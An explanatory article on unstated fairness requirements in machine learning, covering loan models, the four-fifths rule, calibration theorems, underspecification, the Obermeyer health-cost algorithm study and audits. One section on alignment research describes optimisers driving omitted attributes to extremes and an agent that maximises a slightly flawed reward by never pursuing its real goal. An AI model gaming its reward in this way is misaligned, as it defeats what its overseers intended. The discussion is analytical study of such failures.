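# Unstated fairness requirements in machine learning, and how to make them explicit and auditable

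## What is an implicit fairness requirement?

In machine learning, developers fit software to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Banks use it to decide on loans, employers to sort job applications, and hospitals to pick patients for extra care. The people who build and use these systems nearly always expect them to treat men and women, or Black and white applicants, fairly. An implicit fairness requirement is such an expectation that nobody has put into the training objective (the quantity that fitting is meant to improve) or into the tests the system must pass. An explicit one specifies a measure, the groups to compare, a limit, a dataset and someone responsible for checking.

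*A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering* (Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos, 2025) defines fairness requirements as explicit, context-dependent and verifiable statements. An "implicit requirement" is a contradiction in terms under that definition, but the phrase is still useful because people can expect fairness without a written requirement. When a lender turns out to refuse one group far more often than another, customers and regulators may react as if the lender had broken a promise.

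### A loan-approval model

The running example in *Fairness*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, is a bank that wants software to decide on mortgage applications. Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 past loans. Each record holds facts about the borrower, such as income, debts and payment history, along with the outcome, either repayment or default. Engineers call the facts features and the outcome the label.

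To train a model, the engineers choose a type of formula with many adjustable numbers in it, and a computer adjusts the numbers until the formula's predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The training objective defines "as closely as possible". Usually it is an average to minimise:

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ stands for the features of borrower i, yᵢ for whether that borrower repaid, f for the model and n for the number of loans. The loss ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets further from the truth. The sum runs over individual loans, and no term in it refers to a group.

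For a new applicant, the trained model produces a score, say 0.87, which estimates the probability that this person will repay. To turn scores into decisions, the bank has to pick a decision threshold, say 0.80. It approves everyone who scores at or above the threshold and refuses everyone else.

To test the model, the engineers hold out some of the records, perhaps 2,000 loans, and never train on them. They then compare the model's predictions for those loans with what happened. Suppose the model gets 91% of them right. This overall figure would be the same whether the model was right for 91% of borrowers in every group, or for 92% of the 1,800 borrowers in a majority group and 82% of the 200 in a minority group.

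The bank could try to make the model fair at almost any of these points. It could choose a label that records whether the borrower repaid, rather than whether a loan officer approved the loan, since approval reflects the officer's judgement, including any prejudices. It could remove features such as sex, or move the decision threshold. It could add a condition to the training objective, so that training minimises error only among models whose approval rates are similar across groups. Or it could require the held-out test to report results for each group and set a minimum score that every group must reach.

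A fairness requirement is explicit only if it is a condition on the objective or a pass mark in the test. Other choices, of which removing a feature is the standard example, may help, but without a target or a test nobody can tell whether they did. Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) recount in *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* that in 2016 Amazon's delivery software left some Black neighbourhoods out of a free-delivery service, although it did not explicitly use customers' ethnicity. Other data correlated with ethnicity closely enough to stand in for it.

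### From assumption to audit

Inside an organisation, the expectation of fairness starts as an assumption that everyone on the project shares but nobody has acted on. The *Fairness* chapter, drawing on interview research, places most teams at about this stage. Practitioners acknowledge the concern when an interviewer raises it, and at most describe it as something for a later phase. Nguyen and colleagues describe industry practice a little more favourably, as mostly checklists and team discussions.

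Next, the organisation may state fairness as a principle, as Microsoft does in its Responsible AI Standard, where it is one of six. A principle is a public commitment, but an engineer cannot test a model against it. Many sentences that look like requirements cannot be tested either. Ramadan and colleagues give the example of a loan system which must ensure that "applicants are treated fairly regardless of their financial background". A tester cannot know whether this concerns approval rates, false positives or something else. "Financial background" might mean income, employment history or place of residence. Taken literally, the sentence would stop the bank from looking at income, which is a large part of what a lender needs to know. The sentence is also not linked to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which governs American lending.

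Ramadan and colleagues say the vagueness arises partly because experts often don't write down what they know about fairness, and the rest of the knowledge is scattered across many legal and technical documents. *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (2026) gives the same explanation for requirements that nobody can verify.

Measurement by group, the first stage that produces a number, means computing the approval rate or error rate separately for each group. Free software makes this easy, and *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the Fairlearn toolkit, gives formulas for several measures. But nobody has to act on the results unless there is a limit. Enforcement adds one, either by building it into training or by blocking the release of any model that exceeds it. In a bias audit, the last stage, an outsider checks the system's outcomes by group using a stated method, so that the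 public doesn't have to rely on the builder's claims.

Organisations do not always follow this order. Microsoft (2022) explains in *Microsoft's framework for building AI systems responsibly* that its standard records the pattern the company had already followed to improve its speech-to-text technology, so the repair came before the written rule. Sometimes outsiders measure first. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica showed that COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, had unequal error rates across groups, and its maker answered that the tool was fair by two other measures. When nobody has agreed on a measure in advance, an outside check can easily become a dispute about what to measure.

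### Counting by group

Much of the vocabulary for such measurements comes from American discrimination law, which separates disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, for example refusing a mortgage because the applicant is a woman. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A bank that refuses every applicant with a score below 0.80 applies the same rule to everyone but may still refuse one group far more often than another.

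The *Fairness* chapter describes how testers can catch direct use of a characteristic without access to the code, by submitting the same application twice and changing only the applicant's sex. If even one pair gets different answers, that proves the model uses the applicant's sex. To find an unequal impact, testers have to count outcomes.

The simplest way to compare groups is by selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the screening software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for the women it is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8.

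Under the four-fifths rule, US enforcement agencies have generally treated an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disparity large enough to call for scrutiny. The women's ratio in the example is exactly 0.8. If one fewer woman had advanced, it would have been 0.78.

The regulation (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024) qualifies the rule in both directions. A smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. The ratio alone does not reflect sample size, so selection rates of 50% and 40% give an impact ratio of 0.8 however many people applied. If men and women really had equal chances, luck alone would produce a gap at least that wide about 15% of the time with 100 men and 100 women, but less than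 once in 100,000 tries with 1,000 of each.

The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for disparate impact. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace it to Californian guidance from 1972. They found no official reason for the figure, only one participant's recollection of a compromise between a camp that wanted 70% and another that wanted 90%. Federal agencies adopted the rule in their 1978 hiring guidelines and soon explained that it was "not intended as a legal definition" but as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies.

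In court, the plaintiff also needs a relevant population for comparison, a suitable statistical test, and evidence that the practice caused the gap. The defendant can then argue that the practice serves a business necessity, for instance by showing that no less discriminatory alternative exists. According to the *Fairness* chapter, courts often use the four-fifths rule in employment cases. Watkins and Chen dispute this with better documentation, arguing that courts give more weight to significance tests and citing a federal court's decision that technically satisfying the rule was not a sufficient defence.

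The rule is now in doubt even as an enforcement guide. OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, deleted its references to the 1978 guidelines after the Justice Department called the guidelines unlawful in an opinion of June 9, 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House its own proposal to rescind them. The ratio can be calculated regardless of the guidelines' legal status. Fairlearn divides the lowest selection rate by the highest and calls the result the "demographic parity ratio", a name that does not refer to the law.

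### "The model should be fair", rewritten

With these terms, the bank can turn its wish into something that a stranger could check. One version might read:

> Before each release, the bank runs the new model on everyone who applied for a mortgage in the previous twelve months and compares approval rates by sex, by race, and by sex and race combined, counting each applicant once. The lowest rate must be at least 0.9 times the highest. Once the model is in use, the bank repeats the calculation every quarter on the final decisions. The head of credit risk is responsible for the ratio, and an outside auditor recomputes it from the decision records each year. If the ratio falls below 0.9, the bank withholds or withdraws the model until the credit committee approves a correction.

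The metric here is the impact ratio for approvals. It is practical because the bank needs to know only whom it approved, not who would have repaid. Measures that compare error rates require both, and a lender seldom learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. No theory yields the limit of 0.9, so it is a choice that someone at the bank has to defend.

The choice of groups can hide or reveal a gap in approval rates. Suppose four groups have 100 applicants each, and 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women are approved. Men and women then have the same approval rate, 50%, and so do Black and white applicants. Across the four combined groups, however, the ratio of the lowest approval rate to the highest is 0.67.

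The unit of analysis, or what the bank counts, matters just as much. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and the bank approves 50 of each. The 50 refused women all reapply once and are refused again, while the refused men give up. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's is 1.0 if the bank counts people but 0.67 if it counts applications, because the women then have 50 approvals out of 150. The bank must also decide whether to judge the model's output or the final decision after a human underwriter's review. Under the 1978 guidelines, the EEOC and its partner agencies would not usually examine the separate steps if the whole selection process showed no adverse impact.

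Ramadan and colleagues would add another clause on the attributes that the bank may justifiably use even when this disadvantages a group. Their example is the rule that bars blind people from taking a driving test. For a lender, the obvious candidate is income. They also point out that EU law requires organisations to audit high-risk systems for bias, while EU privacy law mostly forbids them to collect the sensitive personal data that such an audit may need.

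Goal F2 of Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard* (2022) is a requirement of roughly this kind. It covers systems that affect who gets resources or opportunities in fields such as finance, employment and housing. The team must identify the groups at risk, including groups that combine several factors, name the metrics and the dataset, and document a maximum difference between the rates at which groups receive the resource. It then evaluates the system against that maximum, reworks the design to narrow the differences, decides how often to repeat the evaluation, and publishes any remaining differences for customers.

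Goal F2 is much more specific than a principle, but less strict than the bank's version. Each team sets its own maximum gap, and the goal does not explicitly forbid release when the gap stays above that maximum. The team documents the "justifiable factors" behind whatever difference remains. The goal does not call for an outside auditor.

The *Fairness* chapter gives a lot of weight to the owner and the consequence, arguing that people easily skip fairness work when responsibility for it is unclear. It calls for a mandatory section on discrimination risks in every requirements document, a fairness measurement each time the software is rebuilt, an audit before release, and a specific person responsible for each.

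### What a number can miss

The bank's new requirement is better than "the model should be fair" because other people can see when the bank fails it. It is much less certain that passing it amounts to fairness. The *Fairness* chapter describes a lender that approves the 20% of white applicants with the lowest risk and a random 20% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet the lender refuses most Black applicants with excellent finances and gives mortgages to some who cannot afford them.

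A different metric would catch that lender but miss other problems. Fairlearn uses the term "formalism trap" for the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of a contested idea like fairness, and notes that group metrics leave out individual experience and the fairness of the procedure. An organisation can therefore replace a vague expectation that people care about with a precise one that they care about less.

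## What kind of fairness does ordinary training produce when nobody asks for any?

A bank that never writes down a fairness requirement still treats groups in some particular way. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) observes that developers typically optimise for accuracy and efficiency, while society also expects models to reflect other values. Part of the outcome is predictable. With plenty of data and informative features, training for accuracy tends to produce scores that mean the same thing in every group. It does not equalise approval rates or error rates, and it can leave a small group with far more mistakes than a large one. Other differences between groups depend on little more than the random numbers used to start training.

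### A small group counts for little in an average

Suppose group A makes up 95% of the bank's borrowers and group B the other 5%. One model gets 10% of A's cases and 40% of B's wrong, so its overall error rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%. Another gets 11% of A's cases and 25% of B's wrong, so its overall error rate is 11.7%. Training that minimises the overall error rate selects the first model, although the second would cut B's error rate by 15 percentage points and raise A's by only one.

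The average loss is always a weighted sum, Σ π_g · R_g, where π_g is a group's share of the data and R_g is its own average loss. Training usually takes small steps in the direction that lowers this average fastest. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *BRIDGE the Gap* that this direction is a sum over groups with the same weights, so each group influences a step in proportion to its share. In this example, cutting B's error by one point lowers the average a nineteenth as much as cutting A's by one point.

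The test case was the automatic marking of short science answers by California eighth-graders, which human raters had scored 0, 1 or 2. Pupils still learning English wrote about 14% of the answers, but their top-scoring answers made up less than 1% of the total. The researchers trained a language model on a deliberately small sample of roughly 1,400 answers to each of five questions. On every question, the gap in top scores between English learners and other pupils was wider in the model's marks than in the human ones, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. This widening was statistically significant on all five questions but small, at 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap in the human marks. Adding 20 more real top-scoring answers by English learners reduced the widening by a third or more on three questions, hardly changed it on the fourth and slightly increased it on the fifth. The results varied a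 lot between runs, so the scarcity of such answers is a plausible cause of the widening but perhaps not the only one.

A low weight does B no harm if one model can serve both groups well. The trouble starts when they need different models. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) works through a case with two features, one that points the same way for everybody and one that points in opposite directions for the two groups. A linear classifier, which adds up the features with fixed weights w₁ and w₂, then has these error rates:

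A: Φ(−(w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂)/‖w‖)  B: Φ(−(−w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂)/‖w‖)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, and μ₁ and μ₂ measure how informative the reversed feature and the shared feature are. When μ₁ and μ₂ both equal 1, a classifier that ignores the reversed feature gets 15.9% wrong in each group, while one that weights the features equally gets 7.9% wrong in A and 50% wrong in B. If A makes up 95% of the data and B makes up 5%, the second classifier has the lower average error, 10.0% against 15.9%. Separate classifiers, or a single model flexible enough to use the reversed feature differently for each group, could reach 7.9% in both.

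One argument for the model with the lowest average loss is that switching to any model with different group losses makes at least one group worse off, as *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves. If the switch made some group better off and no group worse off, the weighted average loss would fall, so the first model would not have been the minimum. But real training seldom reaches the exact minimum, and the proof does not show how much one group would lose compared with what another would gain.

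Small groups also get weaker guarantees. In the framework of *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026), the limit on avoidable error within a group is the limit on the avoidable error it adds to the total, divided by the group's share. For a group with a 5% share, a limit of one percentage point becomes 20 points. A shortage of data can also affect groups of equal size differently. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that the same estimation error in a shared predictor can increase prediction error more for one group than another because their features have different distributions.

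### Accurate scores tend to be calibrated

All this might suggest that ordinary training has no fairness properties at all. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, proved that it has one. By unconstrained learning they mean minimising average loss with no condition about groups, and the property is calibration within groups: among people with a score of 0.8, about 80% repay, whichever group they belong to. They measure the departure from it by the calibration gap,

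cal(f) = E| f(X) − E[Y | f(X), G] |

where f(X) is the score, Y is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 otherwise, G is the group, and E stands for an average. Their benchmark is the ideal score, the true probability of repayment given both a person's features and group. The excess risk, L(f) − L*, is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that of the ideal score. The theorem states that

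cal(f) ≤ 4 · √((L(f) − L*) / κ)

with κ a constant that depends on the loss function and equals 1 for squared error. The same limit covers a related property, sufficiency, which means that once someone knows the score, the group adds no further information about the outcome. For a single group with share p, the limit is 2 · √((L(f) − L*) / (p · κ)), so it is looser for smaller groups.

With squared error, the excess risk equals the average squared distance between the model's score and the ideal score. The ideal score is calibrated in every group by definition, so a score close to it must be nearly calibrated too. Lowering the loss brings the model's score closer to the ideal one and so produces calibration as a by-product.

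The theorem requires a well-behaved loss function, such as squared error or the logistic loss common in credit scoring. The guarantee is useful only when the excess risk is small. That takes enough data, a sufficiently flexible family of models, and, at least if the group matters for the prediction, features that roughly identify the group. Under squared error, an excess risk of 0.0001 limits the calibration gap to 0.04 overall and to about 0.09 for a group that makes up 5% of the population. At an excess risk of 0.01, the overall limit is 0.4, which is too loose to be useful. The coin-toss classifier doesn't contradict the theorem, because it was too rigid to fit both groups and its excess risk was large.

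Liu and colleagues also prove that no learning method can do much better in the worst case. With n training examples, the gap for a group that makes up a fraction p of the population can shrink no faster than 1/√(pn).

Calibration comes at the cost of two other properties. Separation, the counterpart for scores of equalised odds, requires that people with the same outcome get the same scores on average in every group. Independence, the counterpart of demographic parity, requires equal average scores across groups. For the separation gap the paper proves a lower limit:

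sep(f) ≥ C · Q − 2 · √((L(f) − L*) / κ)

Q is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall rate, and C is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the ideal score cannot predict. Suppose two equally large groups repay at 90% and 70%, so that Q is 0.1, and C is 0.8. The ideal score then has a separation gap of at least 0.08. The minimum gap is lower for a worse model and rises as the model improves. The minimum for independence also rises, towards Q. The exception is perfect prediction, where C is zero, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) confirms that only a perfect score can satisfy both separation and sufficiency when groups have different base rates.

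These formulas show only that the gap's lower bound rises, so the gap itself could still move up or down above that bound. Liu and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. In one, a model used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Its scores were calibrated by sex and by race to within the margin of error. As the researchers added training examples, the sufficiency gap shrank but the separation gap did not.

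An accurate model tends to be calibrated even if its builders never think about race. The maker of COMPAS defended it by citing its calibration by race, which is therefore weak evidence that anybody tried to make it fair.

Calibration doesn't make a score good, either. If every applicant's score were their group's average repayment rate, the scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a decision threshold of 0.80 would refuse everyone in the group that repays at 70%. A score can also be calibrated to a badly chosen label. And calibration can be lost when the bank turns scores into decisions. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) explains that sufficiency for a yes-or-no decision amounts to predictive parity, which for a lender means that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group. If most approved applicants in A score about 0.95 and most in B about 0.82, those approved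 in A will repay at a quite different rate from those approved in B, even though the scores are calibrated. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an adequate standard only for those who would expect unconstrained learning to be fair anyway.

### Deleting the protected attribute

An obvious precaution is to remove group membership from the data. Suppose the bank has records of 1,000 borrowers who live in two districts. Within each group, people repay at the same rate in both districts.

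| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (90% repay) | 400 | 100 |
| Group B (70% repay) | 100 | 400 |
| Repayment rate in the district | 86% | 74% |

A model that has the group as a feature scores everyone in A at 0.90 and everyone in B at 0.70. With a threshold of 0.80, the bank approves all of A and none of B. If the bank removes the group feature but keeps the district, the best available scores are 0.86 for the North and 0.74 for the South. The bank then approves everyone in the North and no one in the South, which amounts to 80% of A and 20% of B, an impact ratio of 0.25. The district has no effect on repayment in this example, and the model uses it only because it indicates the group.

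The deletion has also made the scores less accurate. The bank refuses the 100 members of A in the South, although 90% of them would repay. Members of B in the North score 0.86 but repay only 70% of the time. The scores are no longer calibrated within groups, and the average gap is 0.064. The excess risk is 0.0064, for which the theorem allows a gap of up to 0.32, five times the actual gap.

More features make the group easier to recover, and a real application has dozens that correlate with it. Suppose the bank also knows which of two shops a person uses, and that the shop predicts the group as accurately as the district does, with independent errors. If both point to A, the person belongs to A with probability 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%.

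Free text contains even more information about group membership. Wang and colleagues tested whether a simple classifier could tell English learners from other pupils using the language model's internal representation of their answers, comparing only answers with the same score. Given one answer from each group, it would identify the English learner's answer about 79% to 83% of the time, without a field recording who was learning English.

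When Liu and colleagues dropped the protected attribute from the census model, its scores became only slightly less calibrated. The other features may have supplied much of the same information, or the attribute may have added little to begin with. Dropping it ensures that the bank would pass a test that changes only the applicant's sex, but doesn't limit the gap in approval rates.

### Equal test scores, different treatment

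In the earlier example, the models with average errors of 11.5% and 11.7% would make 230 and 234 mistakes in a held-out test of 2,000 loans, a difference that chance could easily reverse. Yet among the 100 test loans from group B, one model would make 40 mistakes and the other 25. A team that looks only at the overall error has no good reason to choose one over the other.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data. If those models differ on a property that nobody tests for, which version the builder gets depends on arbitrary details, such as the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting values.

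Researchers trained ten copies of a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, varying only the random starting values in the final stage of training. Accuracy varied more between copies within some skin types than it did overall, so some copies looked less fair than others. Small samples can also produce such variation, so the researchers shuffled the skin-type labels to estimate how much to expect by chance. Chance could explain the variation for three of the four skin types they tested. For the other, type IV on the Fitzpatrick scale, the variation was larger than chance would usually produce (p = 0.03, with 798 examples). The researchers rightly call this result exploratory, because four independent tests would produce at least one result that low by chance about 11% of the time.

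Their evidence on language is stronger. They trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch with different random seeds, then adapted each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human judgements, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for many professions. The correlation between these leanings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. This correlation was only weakly related to accuracy, so a builder could have had an equally accurate model that relied much less on gender.

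*Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites a study by Ganesh and colleagues that found that group fairness metrics vary substantially across training runs because of randomness in training. The 2026 paper also examines how an audit's verdict depends on the numerical settings used to run a model when the model, records and analyst's choices stay fixed. In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) ask whether picking arbitrarily among equally accurate models is good enough, and conclude that builders should deliberately search for the fairer ones.

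### Do optimisers push what they omit to extremes?

Research on AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, is more pessimistic about missing requirements. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) writes that a system optimising many variables for an objective that depends on only some of them "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) adds that omissions are normal because objectives, like commercial contracts, are routinely too costly or difficult to specify completely.

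Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a formal version of this idea in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Each attribute has a minimum level, and a resource constraint limits how much of them there can be in total. The machine's objective rewards only J of the attributes, where J < L. If the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because as long as one is above it, the machine can reduce that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to increase a rewarded one.

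That need not be a disaster if the floor is tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the person's wellbeing below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must have a low enough floor, and the set of possible states at or above that level of wellbeing must be compact, which loosely means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

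Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's wellbeing. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. If all four start at 5, the total is 20. If the objective rewards only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14.1.

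A loan classifier meets these conditions only in part. It comes closest when the bank has a fixed amount to lend, because every loan to a member of A then leaves less for B. But nobody benefits from unlimited approvals for people who will default, so "more is always better" fails. The floor is also fairly high, because an approval rate cannot fall below zero and an error rate cannot rise above 100%. B's errors still count in the objective, as part of the average, with a weight of 5%. And greater accuracy for one group need not reduce accuracy for the other, as it would if both drew on a common budget.

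A more basic difference is that further optimisation drives omitted attributes to their minimum values in the theorem, whereas Liu and colleagues show that it moves a score towards the true probabilities. The gap between the groups' average scores therefore settles at the gap between their base rates. If the groups repay at rates of 90% and 70%, their average scores approach 0.90 and 0.70 and stay there however long the bank goes on improving the model.

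The decision threshold can still produce extreme results. In the district example, when the model had the group as a feature, a 20-point difference in repayment led to approval rates of 100% and 0%. Real scores vary within groups, so the result would be less extreme, but Russell's warning applies better to a bank's decisions than to its predictions.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose reward gives a little credit for a useful intermediate state as well as for the real goal. Under some conditions, the agent earns the most reward by staying in the intermediate state and never pursuing the goal, so a slight error in the reward can cause severe failure. This can happen in systems that act over time, but not in a classifier that scores each application once, because the classifier has no intermediate state to stay in.

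Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose either holding the omitted attributes constant or letting people revise the objective as they see the results. They acknowledge that holding them constant is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. A lender has an easier task because it can name the groups and count its approvals before it trains a model.

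## Why do teams that want fairness leave it out of targets and tests?

Counting approvals by group takes little work, but teams that want fairness often don't do it. Sometimes a team lost the requirement earlier, when it chose which recorded quantity the model should predict, and no later test checks that choice. In other organisations, nobody has the job of running the test, or nobody has the data for it.

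### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are scarce, so software ranks the patients. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest such tools. Unlike most outside researchers, they had the algorithm's inputs, objective and scores, as well as the patients' later medical records.

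The algorithm's designers had to turn a vague goal into a variable that a dataset contains, a step called problem formulation. The goal was to find the patients with the greatest future health needs. No dataset has a column for that, so the designers trained the algorithm to predict a proxy label, each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Insurance claims record costs well, and sicker people have higher costs on average. The inputs came from the previous year's claims and left out race.

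The study covered 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all in primary care at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored at or above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. Among patients with the same score, the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had worse laboratory results and blood-pressure readings.

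Yet the algorithm predicted costs well, as it was designed to. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs. In the riskiest 5%, these averaged $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The two findings are consistent because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other possible causes, including transport, childcare, distrust of the medical system and doctors' behaviour, but did not measure how much each contributes.

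To estimate the effect on who gets help, they simulated a correction. They repeatedly swapped a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of patients whom the hospital would put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swaps relied on how ill each patient turned out to be, which is information that a model making predictions in advance does not have. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, are therefore wrong to present the rise as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

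A separate experiment did change the label. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, on the same kind of inputs and again without race, but each model predicted something different. They then looked at the top 3% of patients by each model's score in records held out of training.

| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
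|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Switching the label from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubles the Black share of selected patients. A programme meant to prevent emergencies loses almost nothing from the switch, since the selected patients account for 18.2% of avoidable costs instead of 18.7%, but one meant to find expensive patients captures about a quarter less of the spending. *Introducing the Team Card* (2025) attributes the inequity to this choice between cutting costs and widening access to care. If a hospital wants both but never says which matters more, the designers decide for it when they pick a label.

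### What happened after the study

The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original study concerned one algorithm at one medical centre, but the national replication largely resolves the concern about relying on a single centre.

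Publicly, though, Optum disputed the finding. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the company called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals use the cost model alongside other information and, above all, doctors' expertise. The hospital's enrolment figures give this defence little support, since they show that doctors corrected at most a small part of the disparity. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

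New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to another report in the AI Incident Database. Milliman (2020), which sells its own risk models, tested two of them on Medicare patients using the study's definition and reported no sign of racial bias. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (2024), Obermeyer said that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He proposed that developers not be allowed to market a product that predicts costs as one that predicts "health needs".

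### How a model passes against the wrong label

A little algebra shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose a hospital spends a_g dollars on each unit of medical need in group g. If a score s predicts cost perfectly, then a patient's need is

need = s / a_g

If the hospital spends $1,000 per unit of need on group A and $750 on group B, a predicted cost of $6,000 means six units of need in A and eight in B. More data and a more flexible model make the cost prediction more accurate, but they don't close this gap in need. Accurate training tends to make scores calibrated within each group, but only with respect to the label, which here is cost.

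Tests that compare error rates have the same weakness, because they count a decision as correct when it agrees with the label. If a very sick patient received little care, the records show low costs, and the test counts the model's decision to pass over that patient as correct.

Comparing selection rates would have misled an auditor in a different way. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm put forward automatically, so it selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. The impact ratio for white patients was therefore about 0.63. Anyone applying the four-fifths rule would have opened an inquiry into whether the system disadvantaged white patients, even though they were healthier than Black patients at any given score.

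The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type, including this one, but it measured accuracy by how well they predicted costs, the same label this one's designers had chosen. Senator Ron Wyden (2024) was therefore not quite right to explain the failure by saying that "there was nobody watching".

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), which Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues wrote after working with dozens of organisations, describes this as the most common kind of bias they encountered. They warn that no basic check can reveal it. Somebody has to write down the ideal target in words, then compare it with the variable the model predicts. The same mismatch occurs outside medicine. Lenders have no record of "creditworthiness", so models use income. Police forces record arrests, which are a poor measure of crime. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*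 (2025) points out that arrests tend to concentrate in poorer neighbourhoods, whatever their residents do. Hiring models often learn from supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices as well as the employees' work.

### Is an audit too late once the objective is fixed?

From cases like this, Ragnedda and Ruiu conclude that an audit that starts after an institution has settled its objective "may certify an unequal policy with impressive technical documentation". They call this risk "bias laundering", because a political choice about what to predict becomes a technical target and is then presented to the public with an auditor's approval. They want every audit to establish who selected the objective, which alternatives they considered, and why each proxy represents the underlying goal. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that, for the care-management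 algorithm, the developer and the health system should have examined what predicted cost measures and for whom before deployment, with an independent auditor overseeing the work.

The argument is right about audits that accept the objective as given, but too strong as a claim about timing. Obermeyer's team studied the algorithm years after its designers had chosen cost as the label, and still found the problem. They could do so because they had medical records that did not depend on that label and were free to ask more than whether the algorithm predicted costs fairly. An early audit can prevent such a problem from affecting patients. By the time the study appeared, health systems had already been using the scores to allocate care.

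*RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical AI before deployment, requires the second measure to be independent. An auditor must choose a measure of need that is not a function of the training label, that a clinician would defend as tracking need, and that comes from outside the model's training data and features. The rank correlation between patients' scores and this measure must then be at least 0.70. The framework's software prints a warning if an auditor uses the training label as the measure of need, which its designers describe as a common mistake. But they don't make this criterion a condition of release, because the verdict can change with the measure chosen. That is a defensible response to uncertainty, though it means that a model can fail the equity test and still go into service.

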